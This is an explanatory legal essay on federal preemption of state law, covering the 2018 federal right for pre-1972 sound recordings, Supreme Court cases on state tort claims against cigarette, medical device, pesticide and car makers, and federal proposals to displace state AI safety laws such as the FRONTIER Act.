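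Performers' unions and the Recording Academy supported CLASSICS, warning in a letter to senators that older musicians were "literally watching the clock run out" on fair pay (SAG-AFTRA, 2018). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, objected that the record labels had picked the most valuable right and avoided the limits attached to the others. Most library exceptions concern copying and distribution, which CLASSICS left to the states. The bill also gave musicians no right to terminate a licence to a label after 35 years, which they have for newer recordings. Ochoa joined 41 other law professors in opposing the bill, mainly because of its long terms, under which a record from 1923 could have stayed protected for 144 years.

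In 2018 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a rival bill, the ACCESS to Recordings Act. It would have replaced state protection for the old recordings with full federal copyright, lasting the ordinary term of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ended first. The bill closely followed the Copyright Office's recommendation but left out the option to extend protection to 2067. Archivists and some large technology groups backed it, according to OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster. Library associations also backed it, although the American Library Association had earlier opposed federal copyright.

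The performers' groups replied that ACCESS would shorten the period in which old recordings earned royalties. The Illusion of More, a blog that favours strong copyright, calculated that Artie Shaw's "Stardust" would lose protection 31 years earlier than under CLASSICS. It also expected artists and labels to sue each other over who owned the new federal rights. The labels had more reason than performers to object to shorter terms, because their existing rights against copying would have ended sooner. Performers would have gained digital royalties under either bill, though for fewer years under ACCESS.

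ACCESS also raised a constitutional question. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Congressional Research Service noted that replacing a state right with a shorter federal one might violate the clause. CLASSICS largely avoided the problem because state protection was already due to end in 2067.

An official of the Future of Music Coalition, which supported CLASSICS, told OPB that Wyden was threatening to block a Senate vote on the whole package. In September 2018 the Senate passed a compromise that covered copying and distribution, as Wyden wanted, and set terms between those of the two bills. Public Knowledge (2018) welcomed the result and credited Wyden, but conceded that the terms were not perfect.

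### The federal right in Section 1401

The Act put the new right in Section 1401 of Title 17. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Unauthorized Use of Pre-1972 Sound Recordings* sets out the section in full. It prohibits "covered activity", meaning conduct that would have violated the owner's federal rights if the recording had dated from 15 February 1972 or later. The owner can obtain an injunction and damages as though the defendant had infringed a copyright.

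Under the 2018 law, the owner of the Turtles' recording of "Happy Together" has a federal claim against anyone who sells pirated copies today, because those sales would infringe copyright if the band had recorded the song in 1973. The same test applies to adapting a recording and to breaking a digital lock that protects it.

The test also covers digital performances. A satellite or internet radio service can play "Happy Together" without permission if it pays the same statutory royalty that applies to newer recordings, half of which goes to performers. An on-demand service has to negotiate a licence. This requirement settles the question Judge Fahey raised in New York, but only for future plays. AM and FM broadcasts still require no federal royalty for the recording. The Act also required owners who had settled with Sirius XM since 2015 to pay performers half of what remained, after legal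 costs, of the money received for eligible transmissions, less anything they had already paid the performers.

An owner who wants statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss, must first file with the Copyright Office a schedule listing the recording, the artist and the owner. These damages are generally available only for uses that occur more than 90 days after the Office indexes the schedule. Ochoa calls the procedure "baroque" and asks why Congress did not simply grant ordinary copyright and let owners register it.

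*Remembering the CLASSICs* (Price 2019) attributes the separate right largely to concern about the Takings Clause. But a different name for the federal right would not help an owner who had lost years of state protection. The extra years of protection and the new digital royalties are probably a better defense against a takings claim.

Section 1401 contains no criminal penalties. Ochoa thinks the Act also displaces state laws against record piracy, at least for conduct after it took effect. If he is right, Congress ended the kind of prosecution that the Supreme Court upheld in *Goldstein*.

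### Limits on the new right

Congress expressly applied fair use and the federal exceptions for libraries to claims under Section 1401. One exception ordinarily lets libraries copy and share a published work for preservation, scholarship or research during the last twenty years of its copyright, if nobody is selling it in the normal way and no copy is available at a reasonable price. Congress let libraries use this exception immediately for pre-1972 recordings. It did so by replacing a phrase that includes the words "published work", so the exception seems to cover unpublished recordings too.

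The Act also created a procedure for noncommercial uses of recordings that are not on the market. An archive that wants to put such a recording online must search for it in the Copyright Office's schedules and on the major music services. If it finds nothing, it files a notice describing the planned use. The owner then has 90 days to object and does not have to give a reason. If the owner does not object, the archive can go ahead.

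The procedure is manageable for one disc but slow for a large collection. Price cites an estimate that American cultural institutions hold about 46 million recordings, most of them unpublished. She concludes that the Act offers no workable way to digitise collections that large, and that archives also need changes to the general library exceptions.

Congress also ended the disagreement over internet hosts. The safe harbours in section 512 now apply to claims under Section 1401, so a host that meets their conditions has the same protection for pre-1972 recordings as for later ones. Section 230's broader immunity does not apply, even in the Ninth Circuit, because the Act classifies Section 1401 as an intellectual property law.

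### How long protection lasts

Section 1401 protects a recording for 95 years after the year of its first publication, plus an additional period that depends on that year. The examples below use the periods summarised in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Classics Protection and Access Act*.

| First publication | Additional period | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1923 | Until 31 December 2021 | A 1922 recording lost protection at the end of 2021 |
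| 1923–1946 | 5 years | A 1940 recording is protected until 31 December 2040 |
| 1947–1956 | 15 years | A 1950 recording is protected until 31 December 2060 |
| All other pre-1972 recordings, including unpublished ones | Until 15 February 2067 | A 1967 recording is protected until 15 February 2067 |

For a recording first published in 1940, the 95 years end on 31 December 2035 and the additional five years end on 31 December 2040, after which anyone can copy it. For "Happy Together", first published in 1967, the 95 years end on 31 December 2062 and the additional period ends on 15 February 2067.

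How this changed the length of protection depends on the state. New York would have protected both recordings until 2067, so the 1940 recording lost about 26 years there and "Happy Together" lost none. California's statute protected old recordings only until 15 February 2047, so the 1940 recording lost about six years there. "Happy Together" gained twenty, because the federal term displaces shorter state terms as well as longer ones.

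Ochoa cannot find a convincing reason for the additional periods. If Congress meant to compensate owners for lost years of state protection, the oldest recordings should have received the longest additional periods, because their owners lost the most. Instead, the Act gives a longer period to recordings from 1947 to 1956 than to those from 1923 to 1946. He suspects Congress simply wanted to give the owners of popular records a few more years of royalties.

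### Two preemption rules

The Act treats future and past conduct separately. The amended Section 301(c) applies the general preemption rule in subsection (a) to activities that begin on or after 11 October 2018. If a pirate started selling copies of "Happy Together" in 2019, the recording's owner can sue under Section 1401 but no longer has a state copyright claim. State claims that are not equivalent to copyright can survive under subsection (b), so the extra-element test now applies to old recordings as well as new ones.

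Section 1401(e) bars state copyright claims over some digital transmissions made before that date and the copies needed to make them. The transmission must be one that would have qualified for the statutory licence, or been exempt from royalties, had the recording been newer. Unless the transmission was exempt, the service must also have paid, either under an agreement with the owner, including a settlement, or by paying statutory royalties within 270 days of enactment for all eligible transmissions in the three years before the Act.

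Suppose an internet radio service played "Happy Together" in 2016 without paying. If it paid the statutory royalties by 8 July 2019 and reported its use of the recordings, the owner lost any state copyright claim over those plays, even if the owner called the claim "record piracy" instead of copyright. If the service did not pay, the claim survived, but the owner still had to show that state law gave it a performance right. Section 1401(e) expressly leaves open whether such rights existed.

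Neither rule bars a state claim against someone who sold pirated discs in 2015 and then stopped. Section 301(c) covers only activity since the Act, and the other rule is limited to digital transmissions. An on-demand streaming service could also face a state claim over plays from before the Act, because it would not have qualified for the statutory licence.

### What state law still decides

Section 1401 gives the federal right to whoever had the exclusive right to reproduce the recording "under the laws of any State" on the day before the Act became law. This follows the Copyright Office's answer to the record companies in 2011, but it brings old ownership disputes into federal law. Feaster pointed out that California's civil and criminal statutes defined the owner differently. A court may have to choose between such definitions to decide who may sue, and Section 1401 does not specify which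 state's law prevails if two states' laws lead to different owners. Federal law governs transfers made since the Act, which generally require a signed document.

The other remaining question concerns free over-the-air radio and television. The amended Section 301(c) does not "affirm or negate" the preemption of state claims over nonsubscription broadcasts that fall outside Section 1401. Any preemption of those claims applies as it did the day before the Act. If a state legislature required FM stations to pay for playing "Happy Together", a court would have to decide whether the old Section 301(c) protected that new right. Fahringer's argument that the old text preserved only existing rights would still matter, and the dormant Commerce Clause might too.

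Price writes that state law still governs all public performances other than digital audio transmissions. Ochoa reads the exception more narrowly, as covering only free (nonsubscription) broadcasts, which fits the text better. A bar that plays a record to its customers is not making such a broadcast, so the general preemption rule applies. On his reading, a state can no longer require the bar to pay the recording's owner, and Section 1401 does not require it to pay either.

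So far the broadcast exception preserves only a possible right, since Flo & Eddie lost in all three states where it sued. After the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision, Ochoa told Courthouse News that artists would have to ask Congress for royalties from traditional radio and television.

Congress did not specify how Section 1401 affects foreign recordings that already had federal copyright under a 1994 statute. Ochoa's *Reconciling Copyright "Restoration" for Pre-1972 Foreign Sound Recordings* considers whether the new right replaces that copyright, supplements it or does not apply. If it does not apply, those recordings do not get the Act's longer terms, and the services that play them lack its protection against past claims.

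### Did the lawsuits cause the Act?

The lawsuits clearly influenced the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Music Modernization Act* (2018), its report on the pre-compromise version, mentions class actions in California, Florida and New York "with varying outcomes". The committee expected CLASSICS to "end the need for state litigation", although it wrote more about the income of ageing performers. Ochoa also treats the lawsuits as background to the Act and credits the Act with largely removing the need for state-by-state litigation over performance rights. That judgement concerns the Act's effect and doesn't establish how much the lawsuits contributed to its passage.

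In September 2011, almost two years before Flo & Eddie first sued, Representative Jared Polis introduced the *Sound Recording Simplification Act*, which would have deleted Section 301(c). That December, the Copyright Office recommended federal copyright for pre-1972 sound recordings.

The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Conyers Introduces "RESPECT Act" to Ensure Fairness for Music Legends* (2014) announced a second bill on 29 May 2014. The lawsuits had begun by then, but Judge Gutierrez's ruling in California, the first in Flo & Eddie's favour, was still four months away. The RESPECT Act would have required digital services that used the statutory licence to pay for recordings of any age. Complete Music Update, a trade publication, reported that the record industry was lobbying for legislation instead of leaving the question to the courts. The 2014 rulings therefore cannot explain why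 the industry went to Congress, though the lawsuits may have encouraged it.

The later rulings probably made a compromise easier. Issa and Nadler introduced CLASSICS seven months after New York's highest court rejected a performance right, when owners had good reason to prefer a federal royalty to more litigation. Digital services still faced an appeal in California, and a compromise could protect them from past claims. Those incentives help explain the digital royalty and the protection in Section 1401(e). They explain less well why Congress also federalised copying and shortened many terms, changes that Wyden and the archivists had sought for reasons unrelated to the Turtles' lawsuits.

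## What have courts done with state claims under federal safety statutes?

Section 301 concerns rights in creative works, whereas AI bills are largely about product safety. Congress has also displaced some state law on cigarettes, medical devices, cars and pesticides. People injured by those products sued the manufacturers under state tort law, the mostly judge-made law on compensation for harm, and the Supreme Court had to decide which claims survived. Its answers have depended on whether the words of the federal statute cover common-law duties or only state statutes and regulations and, if a claim survives those words, whether it would obstruct a choice the federal government has made.

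### Cigarettes and the word "requirement"

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer. She and her husband sued three cigarette companies under New Jersey law. She died of the cancer in 1984, and their son continued the case after her husband died too. Federal law had required a health warning on every packet since 1966, and the companies argued that it protected them from state claims over their conduct after that date.

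In 1965 Congress barred states and federal agencies from requiring any "statement relating to smoking and health" in cigarette advertising, or any such statement on packets other than the federal warning. In 1969 it rewrote the advertising part of this preemption clause to bar states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on advertising or promotion.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 wording displaced only rules in which a legislature or agency prescribed a particular warning. The Court split three ways over the 1969 wording. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that "requirement" also covers common-law duties, because the threat of damages can govern a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation. He then examined each claim separately. Three justices thought the clause displaced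 none of the damages claims and two thought it displaced all of them, so Stevens's middle position decided the outcome.

| Claim about conduct after the 1969 Act | Result | Stevens's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should have carried stronger warnings | Preempted | This is a state requirement about advertising, based on smoking and health |
| Advertising played down the federal warning | Preempted | A ban on playing down risks is the reverse side of a duty to warn |
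| The companies tested and researched their products carelessly | Survives | The duty does not concern advertising or promotion |
| The companies broke promises they made in advertisements | Survives | The companies, not the state, imposed this duty |
| The companies lied about material facts | Survives | The duty not to deceive is not based on smoking and health |
| The companies conspired to mislead the public | Survives | The duty not to conspire to commit fraud is equally general |

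Stevens considered the duty underlying a claim rather than the claim's name, as courts do when they apply the extra-element test in copyright cases. His treatment of promises also resembles Judge Easterbrook's reasoning in *ProCD* four years later.

The method's result depends heavily on how broadly a judge describes the duty. Justice Blackmun objected that a failure-to-warn claim could equally rest on a general duty to tell consumers about known risks. Justice Scalia objected that a fraud claim about the dangers of cigarettes is based on smoking and health. Stevens conceded that each position had "some conceptual attraction" and relied instead on what Congress probably wanted. He reasoned that Congress had shown no wish to free the companies from long-standing fraud law, and that a ban on false statements does not vary between states as warning rules can. The Court applied his reading of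 "based on smoking and health" again in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008) and held that the clause did not expressly preempt the claim.

Stevens cited Section 301 in a footnote as an example of a statute that expressly preserves common-law claims. The cigarette statute had no such savings clause, but he did not think its absence meant that Congress had displaced every common-law claim, because Congress had preempted some and left others alone.

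### Medical devices and the depth of federal review

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar state requirements on safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for a device. The manufacturer of a new high-risk device could bring it to market in two ways. It could seek premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and had to find a reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective. Or it could show that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a review that took the FDA about 20 hours.

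Medtronic used the shorter process for a pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA cleared the lead in 1982 but told the company that it was not endorsing the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She sued Medtronic for negligence and for strict liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

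In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's state-law claims over a pacemaker lead proceed. The federal rules on manufacturing and labelling that Medtronic relied on applied to almost all devices, so they set no specific requirement for the lead. The FDA's clearance did not set one either, because the agency had compared the lead with older products without formally reviewing its safety.

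The Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), where the device had premarket approval. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's coronary artery to ten atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna claimed that Medtronic had designed, labelled and manufactured the catheter defectively.

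Scalia, writing for the Court, held that the 1976 clause displaced these claims. The FDA had reviewed this catheter, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting its safety without the agency's permission. A verdict requiring a safer but less effective catheter would have upset the balance the FDA had struck. He also thought juries were poorly suited to making that tradeoff, because they see the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped.

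The Riegels argued that negligence law covers all products and so is not a requirement "with respect to" medical devices. Scalia replied that nothing in the clause limited it to state rules that single out devices. An FDA regulation did exempt some state requirements "of general applicability", such as electrical codes, but the FDA told the Court that this exemption did not cover general tort duties. Scalia found the agency's explanation "less than compelling" but held that the regulation could not change the result. His reasoning matters for AI bills that would preserve "generally applicable" laws because it shows that judges might not exempt ordinary negligence law from a preemption clause.

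Justice Stevens agreed with the result but found no evidence that Congress in 1976 had seen lawsuits as an obstacle to new devices. He thought Congress had acted against state approval systems such as California's. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, pointed out that Congress passed the Act after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive had injured many women and prompted more than 500 lawsuits. She found it hard to believe that Congress would have taken away such claims without comment.

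Ginsburg has the stronger historical argument. Scalia wrote that Congress is entitled to know what meaning the Court will give to terms that often appear in statutes, and he cited *Cipollone* for the view that "requirements" include common-law duties. But Congress wrote the device clause 16 years before *Cipollone*, so it could not have relied on that definition. Scalia's better argument is that a jury's verdict can interfere with the FDA's decision as much as a state regulation can.

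*Riegel* affects fewer devices than its broad language might suggest. In 2005 the FDA granted premarket approval to only 32 devices, while it cleared 3,148 as substantially equivalent to older ones. A state can still award damages for a breach of FDA rules, because the state duty then parallels the federal one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012), lower courts later disagreed about which claims were parallel.

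### Pesticides and parallel duties

The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers alleged that a weedkiller had damaged their crops and that its label had misled them about where it would work. The Supreme Court held that "requirements" include common-law duties, but that a state duty is not preempted if it is equivalent to a federal one. Federal law prohibits selling a "misbranded" pesticide, one whose label is false or omits a necessary warning, so a state can award damages for the same fault.

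The Court declined to hold the farmers' claims preempted. It later explained in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not assessed whether the product was effective, so a verdict on its effectiveness would not contradict any federal decision.

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million solely because the label had no cancer warning. The jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning since 1974. After the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as a probable carcinogen, the EPA reviewed the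 evidence again and still considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Durnell had argued that his claim was parallel because Missouri law and the federal statute both require adequate warnings. Justice Kavanaugh thought this described the two duties too generally. The EPA had decided which warnings were adequate for this product, and Monsanto could not add a cancer warning without the agency's approval. A verdict requiring one therefore added to the federal requirement. Kavanaugh considered *Riegel* decisive because the device clause is nearly identical and the FDA also reviews safety before approving a label.

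Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that the EPA's approval of a label is not a requirement. Under the statute, registration of a pesticide is only initial evidence that its label complies, and it is no defence to a charge of misbranding. She cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999 with no warning that the product could leak. The agency later fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

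Jackson's example weakens Kavanaugh's argument that the EPA would be very unlikely to penalise a company for using an approved label. It helps Durnell less, because in that case the EPA itself had concluded that the label was inadequate, whereas it had not changed its judgement on cancer. But Jackson also explained that parallel lawsuits are useful because they encourage manufacturers to look for new risks. After *Durnell*, the public has to rely on the EPA to act on the evidence.

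*Durnell* resolved a disagreement among lower courts, most of which had rejected Monsanto's argument. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reported that the decision blocked thousands of state lawsuits. Experts had told WPLN, in *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, that such a ruling could narrow the company's liability in tens of thousands of lawsuits. The law firm Wiley read the decision more narrowly in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), concluding that federal law displaces a claim over a missing health warning if the EPA has assessed the data and decided that the label does not need one.

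The pesticide clause covers only labelling and packaging, so a claim that the product was badly designed should fall outside it. States also keep their power over sales, and Kavanaugh noted that a state could ban a pesticide outright, even though its juries cannot award damages because an approved label lacked a cancer warning. The ruling may matter for other products, since he pointed to similar clauses in several other federal statutes. The law firm Dechert lists over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods among the products those clauses cover.

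### Cars and the limits of a savings clause

The preemption clause of the 1966 car safety statute barred states from setting a "safety standard" that differed from a federal standard on the same subject. Its savings clause provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt" anyone from liability under common law. The two clauses had led to years of conflicting rulings, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000).

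Alexis Geier was injured while driving a 1987 Honda Accord that had no passive restraints, which are devices such as airbags and automatic seat belts that work without any action by the passenger. She claimed the car was defectively designed because it had no airbag. The Department of Transportation had required manufacturers to fit passive restraints in some, but not all, of their 1987 cars.

In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court first held that the federal statute's preemption clause did not cover Geier's tort claim. The statute also had a savings clause for common-law liability, which would have had no claims to save if "safety standard" in the preemption clause included every tort duty. But the Court then held that the savings clause did not prevent conflict preemption. The clause stopped a manufacturer from arguing that compliance with a federal standard was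 by itself a complete defence, but nothing in its wording suggested that Congress wanted to save claims that conflicted with federal regulations.

The Court found such a conflict by five votes to four. The Department wanted manufacturers to introduce passive restraints gradually and to try different kinds, partly because it feared that the public would reject a single compulsory device. A state duty to put airbags in every car like Geier's would have defeated that plan.

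The same federal standard was at issue in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), but the claim survived. A passenger in a Mazda minivan died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in a rear inner seat. Her family claimed the seat should have had a lap-and-shoulder belt. The standard let manufacturers install either kind, and Mazda argued that under *Geier* a state could not take that choice away.

The Court unanimously disagreed. The Department had allowed lap belts in those seats mainly because it doubted that lap-and-shoulder belts were worth their cost. It had not wanted a mixture of belts for its own sake, so a verdict requiring lap-and-shoulder belts would not defeat any important federal objective. If every option in a federal standard displaced state law, the savings clause would protect very little, because most standards leave manufacturers some choice.

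This distinction is sensible but hard to apply in advance. The standard permitted two options in each case, and a manufacturer would have to study the Department's explanations to learn which choice had preemptive force. An agency can make this easier by stating, when it issues a standard, whether it means to allow stricter state duties.

The original Section 301(c) had stronger wording than the car statute's savings clause. Its bar on limiting state rights could also support an argument against conflict preemption, at least where the conflict came from the Copyright Act.

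### Whether Congress responded

Congress has seldom changed these clauses after the Court interpreted them. Three bills introduced in 2009 and 2010 would have reversed *Riegel*, but none became law, and as of January 2012 the Congressional Research Service had found no similar bill in the next Congress. The device clause's wording was unchanged when the Court quoted it in *Durnell*, and the car statute's savings clause remains in force.

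In 2009 Congress let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content, and it left *Cipollone* in place. In a 1986 statute on smokeless tobacco, it had barred states from requiring their own health warnings but expressly preserved damages claims. The 1969 cigarette statute had no such provision for damages claims, and much of the justices' disagreement in *Cipollone* was over whether it preempted them.

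By contrast, Congress replaced Section 301(c) in 2018, probably in part because record owners, streaming services and archives could each gain from a compromise. After *Riegel*, device manufacturers already had the protection they wanted, and injured patients had little to offer them in exchange for giving it up.

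## What would federal AI proposals displace, and what would they leave to the states?

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute displacing state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The main proposals since then have been narrower and have offered federal safety duties in exchange. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would displace state rules on three subjects, with no end date.

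### The 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the text exempted laws that made AI easier to develop or use. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that it also exempted generally applicable laws, and that it would have replaced the laws it blocked with "essentially nothing".

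The ban was broad because it covered both the making and the use of AI. It would have applied to a state rule on how a laboratory tests a new model and to one on how an employer uses software to screen job applicants. But it stopped only enforcement, so a legislature could still have passed an AI law and enforced it after the ten years ended.

Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the package. That margin probably overstates the opposition to preemption. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority but restricts what they can contain. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, attributed the defeat to how the sponsors had drafted the ban to fit those rules, not to near-unanimous opposition to a ban. It also reported that Senator Ted Cruz had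 already promised to revive the proposal.

### What an executive order can do

In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress, by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. He also asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety and on states' own purchase and use of AI.

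The order did not displace any state law, because a president can override one only under the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a particular state law breaches the Constitution, for example under the dormant Commerce Clause, or conflicts with an existing federal statute. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was a court fight over Colorado's AI law by October 2026. Colorado had meanwhile replaced its law on algorithmic bias with a milder one, SB 189.

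### The June draft and the word "development"

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI. According to Bullock, she decided to back the bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence.

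Section 121 of the draft would have forbidden states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The first phrase, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, goes further than the moratorium because it would also have stopped legislatures from passing new laws of this kind. But the draft applied to fewer kinds of law, since the second phrase covers only development and does not mention AI systems or automated decisions.

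The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as setting the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model (adjusting it with further training), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the draft's approach to American car law, under which federal rules govern how manufacturers build cars and states govern how people drive them.

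Section 121 also had a savings clause. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it preserved generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office said it expected the clause to preserve, for example, product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, employment, copyright, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material. The whole section would have expired three years after enactment.

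The line between development and deployment is less clear than the comparison with cars suggests. A state law requiring companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves seems to regulate a product on sale, which the draft would have left to the states. But a company might have to retrain its model to obey the law, and the draft classed training as development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected laws of this kind, which require changes to a model before its release, to cause the most difficulty. Bullock put Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act among the laws that Section 121 might or might not displace.

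### Which state laws the sponsors named

Trahan's office divided the affected laws into those the draft would "federalize" and those it would preempt. It put California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in the first group. All three require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits.

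The second group was two California laws. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have displaced part of SB 942.

Section 121 would have barred states from enforcing either group of provisions, but the two groups differed in what would have replaced them. Similar federal duties would have replaced those in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. For watermarks, a federal agency would have written voluntary standards, and smaller developers would have had no duty to describe their training data. On the House Judiciary Committee's reading in 1976, Section 301 of the Copyright Act had a similar effect on newer sound recordings, because it barred states from granting a performance right that federal law withheld.

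Bullock considers it almost certain that Section 121 would also have displaced Colorado's SB 189, some California privacy regulations on automated decisions, and Texas's AI statute, TRAIGA. TRAIGA prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said the draft would preserve laws on such material, but it was referring to laws that apply generally, and TRAIGA's ban applies specifically to AI development. If Bullock is right, the draft would have displaced this ban, a result that few members of Congress would want to defend.

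### Federal duties in the June draft

In return, the draft would have put federal duties on developers of frontier models. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Developers would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model's intended uses and risks by the time they released it. They would also have had to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have asked courts to order compliance.

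In some respects these duties were weaker than the state laws they would have replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The draft also left out both states' requirement that large developers keep ownership information on file with a state agency. It protected whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal AI law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

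But the federal government could have enforced some of the duties better than any state. Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Under the draft, the Center would have licensed auditors and written rules on conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department could also have set minimum standards for the published safety plans. California has no such power over the plans that SB 53 requires, and Bullock calls xAI's published plan "barebones".

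According to the Cato Institute, most of the federal duties would have lapsed after three years along with the preemption clause, unless Congress renewed them. Cato worried that the country would build a system of oversight and then lose it. But the shared deadline might have made renewal easier, since AI companies would have wanted to keep the preemption and safety advocates the duties. If Congress had not renewed the preemption clause, the states would have regained their powers.

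### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925, drops the ban on regulating development. Section 9 instead lists three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- disclosing information about catastrophic risks, such as safety plans and test results;
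- audits and other assessments of those risks by outsiders, including any requirement to obtain approval before releasing a model;
- reporting safety incidents to a government.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

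Section 9 preserves four state powers. States can apply generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". They can regulate the businesses and people who use AI, provided the regulations impose no duties on developers over how they train, evaluate or release models. They can pass laws to protect minors from AI, and they can decide how their own governments buy and use it.

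According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It would probably leave California's laws on training data and watermarks alone, since neither is about catastrophic risk. It also appears to leave room for some safety rules stricter than any in the bill. For example, a state law that simply prohibited releasing a model able to help terrorists build a biological weapon would require no disclosure, audit or incident report, so the words of Section 9 do not cover it. A developer could still argue that the law conflicts with the federal scheme.

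The clause is narrower in subject matter than Section 121, but it has no sunset and so would last longer. It also omits the June draft's express protection for common-law remedies. Most lawsuits over injuries caused by AI would fall outside the three subjects anyway. But no provision would plainly save a claim that a developer failed to disclose a catastrophic risk, and the Supreme Court has often read the word "requirement", which Section 9 uses, to include common-law duties.

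Another uncertainty is the meaning of "new", which Section 9 does not define. It could mean obligations that states impose after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive, contrary to the sponsors' intent. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal bill. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports the sponsors' reading, since a state can enforce only a law it already has.

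#### Companies that neither government would regulate

The bill imposes more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A frontier developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and has revenue above $50 million must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan. One with $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion must also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

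Section 9 has no such thresholds and protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless that entity only deploys it. Suppose a company has spent $600 million on AI in the past three years and trains a frontier model. Federal law would not require it to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor, and no state could require either. The official in charge of the system could raise the thresholds as technology changes but could not lower them, so more companies could end up in this position.

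This may be deliberate. The sponsors want to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, and state regulation of those companies would defeat that aim. But the sponsors' summary describes Section 9 as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies", which is accurate for the subjects the bill covers but not for the companies it covers.

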